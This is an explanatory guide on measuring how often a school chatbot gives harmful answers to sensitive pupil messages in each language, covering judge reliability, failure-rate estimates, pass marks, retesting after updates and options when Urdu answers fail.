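An LLM judge can sort the answers, but in the joint exercise by government AI institutes, the judge missed about half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese. Speakers of each language therefore need to check some of the answers the judge accepts as well as the ones it rejects.

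For example, a judge might reject ten of 370 Urdu answers and accept the other 360. Urdu speakers agree that eight of the ten are bad. They also read a random 100 of the accepted answers and find two more bad ones. At that rate, the 360 accepted answers would include about seven bad ones, for a total of 15. The estimated failure rate is then 4.1%, compared with 2.7% from the judge alone.

This estimate is rough, because two bad answers in a sample of 100 could mean anywhere from two to about 22 among the 360. For questions about self-harm or abuse, it would be better for speakers to read every answer. At two minutes each, 370 answers take about 12 hours. The speakers should not see the judge's verdicts before grading, and a second speaker should grade some of the same answers to show how often speakers disagree.

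### From failure rates to bad answers

A failure rate is easier to judge when a network estimates how many bad answers pupils would get. Suppose a network's pupils send 200,000 messages a week, and 0.1% of these, or 200, are sensitive, such as a question about self-harm. If 2% of the sensitive messages get bad answers, that is four a week, or 144 over a 36-week school year. If 6% do, it is 12 a week, or 432 over the year.

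The results depend heavily on the assumption that 0.1% of messages are sensitive. If 0.5% were, there would be 20 or 60 bad answers a week. The estimate also requires a failure rate measured on messages similar to those pupils send. A rate measured mostly on requests for dangerous instructions doesn't show how often the chatbot will fail a pupil who is asking for help.

Totals can also hide a high failure rate in a language that accounts for few messages. If 5% of the messages are in Urdu, about ten sensitive Urdu messages arrive each week. At a 6% failure rate, the network would have roughly one bad answer in Urdu every 12 days, few enough that staff might never notice a pattern. But a pupil who writes in Urdu would face three times the risk of a pupil whose language has a 2% rate. A network should therefore base its pass mark on the failure rate in each language as well as the total number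 of bad answers.

The network should choose the pass mark before it sees the results. One option is to require an upper bound on the failure rate below 2%, which with 370 prompts allows at most two failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test only about 29% of the time, so a network that wants to avoid rejecting good products has to use more prompts. Some answers, such as encouragement to self-harm, should fail the chatbot even if they happen only once.

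### Retesting after updates

A vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or appearance. The English standards call for suppliers to test new versions before release, and a network can require in its contract that these tests cover every language on its list. The network should also repeat its own test, since a new model may be safer in English but less safe in Urdu. Changes to the filter or standing instructions are also reasons to retest.

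Small changes in the results may be due to chance. Suppose the old version had no failures in 300 prompts and the new one has three. If both versions were equally safe, all three failures would come from the new one about one time in eight. With five failures, this would happen only about one time in 32. Staff should read the bad answers in either case, because even one can reveal a fault that the vendor needs to fix.

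The retest should keep most of the old prompts for comparison and add some new ones each time. If the prompts never change, the vendor may correct the known failures without improving answers to similar questions.

### What to do when a language fails

If the chatbot passes in English but not in Urdu, the network has several options.

| Choice | What it can prevent | What pupils may lose | Evidence |
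|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict functions | Harm from open-ended conversations | Help with anything outside a few school tasks | Inference; MinorBench shows only that instructions can narrow what a model answers |
| Add a translated check | Some of the bad answers | Speed, and some harmless answers that the check blocks | General tests of filters |
| Route sensitive topics to staff | Reliance on the chatbot in a crisis | Privacy | Standards in England call for alerts; no results by language |
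| Delay launch | Bad answers from the school's own chatbot | All the benefits of the chatbot | Inference; Estonian pupils already used other chatbots |

Restricting functions is quick and cheap. The chatbot might still explain fractions or correct grammar in Urdu, but answer any personal message with a fixed reply that a counsellor has written in Urdu. This avoids the errors a generated answer could contain. However, the product first has to recognise the message as personal, and a filter that is weak in Urdu may miss it.

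A translated check is a better choice if the chatbot is useful in Urdu and fails only occasionally. If the check catches 78% of bad answers, a failure rate of 6% would fall to about 1.3%. The check seems likely to miss the same slang and mixed spelling that confused the chatbot, which would make the improvement smaller. The network would have to rerun its Urdu prompts, including the harmless ones, with the check in place.

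Routing sensitive topics to staff gives the pupil a person to talk to, but it can create a lot of work. For example, a detector that catches 90% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce about 1,180 alerts a week across the whole network, only 180 of them genuine. Handling them at five minutes each would take nearly 100 hours. Urdu alone would account for about 59 alerts and five hours, which one Urdu-speaking counsellor could manage. Pupils also write at night, so the chatbot must still give them an emergency number at once.

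The law may limit this option. England's standards call for products to alert the safeguarding lead to possible disclosures, but in Estonia teachers can't read the chat without consent. A chatbot there could urge a pupil to contact a counsellor, but the school couldn't simply forward the conversation. Pupils may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know staff will see what they write, although this is an inference, not a finding from these programmes.

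If a network delays its own chatbot, which seems the most cautious choice, many pupils will use one that it hasn't tested and can't adjust. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian pupils were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before AI Leap. Some pupils in the foundation's survey preferred ordinary ChatGPT to the school app. But pupils may trust a chatbot more because their school provides it, which gives the school a stronger reason not to launch one that it knows is unsafe.

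Each option can also be unfair. The pupils who write in Urdu may be recent arrivals who most need explanations in their own language, and a restricted chatbot would give them less help than their classmates get. The full chatbot would expose them to three times as many bad answers on sensitive topics. Holding the chatbot back from everyone would treat all pupils alike, but it would deny a useful tool to the pupils for whom it works.

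The fairest compromise is usually to keep schoolwork available in Urdu, restrict only the topics the chatbot failed on, and send pupils with questions on those topics to a staff member who speaks Urdu. A delay makes more sense if the chatbot also gets ordinary schoolwork wrong in Urdu, because pupils then miss little by waiting. Any restriction should depend on the language of the message, not the pupil's recorded home language, so that an Urdu speaker who writes in English gets the same chatbot as everyone else. The network should tell families about the restriction and agree a retest date with the vendor, or a temporary limit could easily become permanent.
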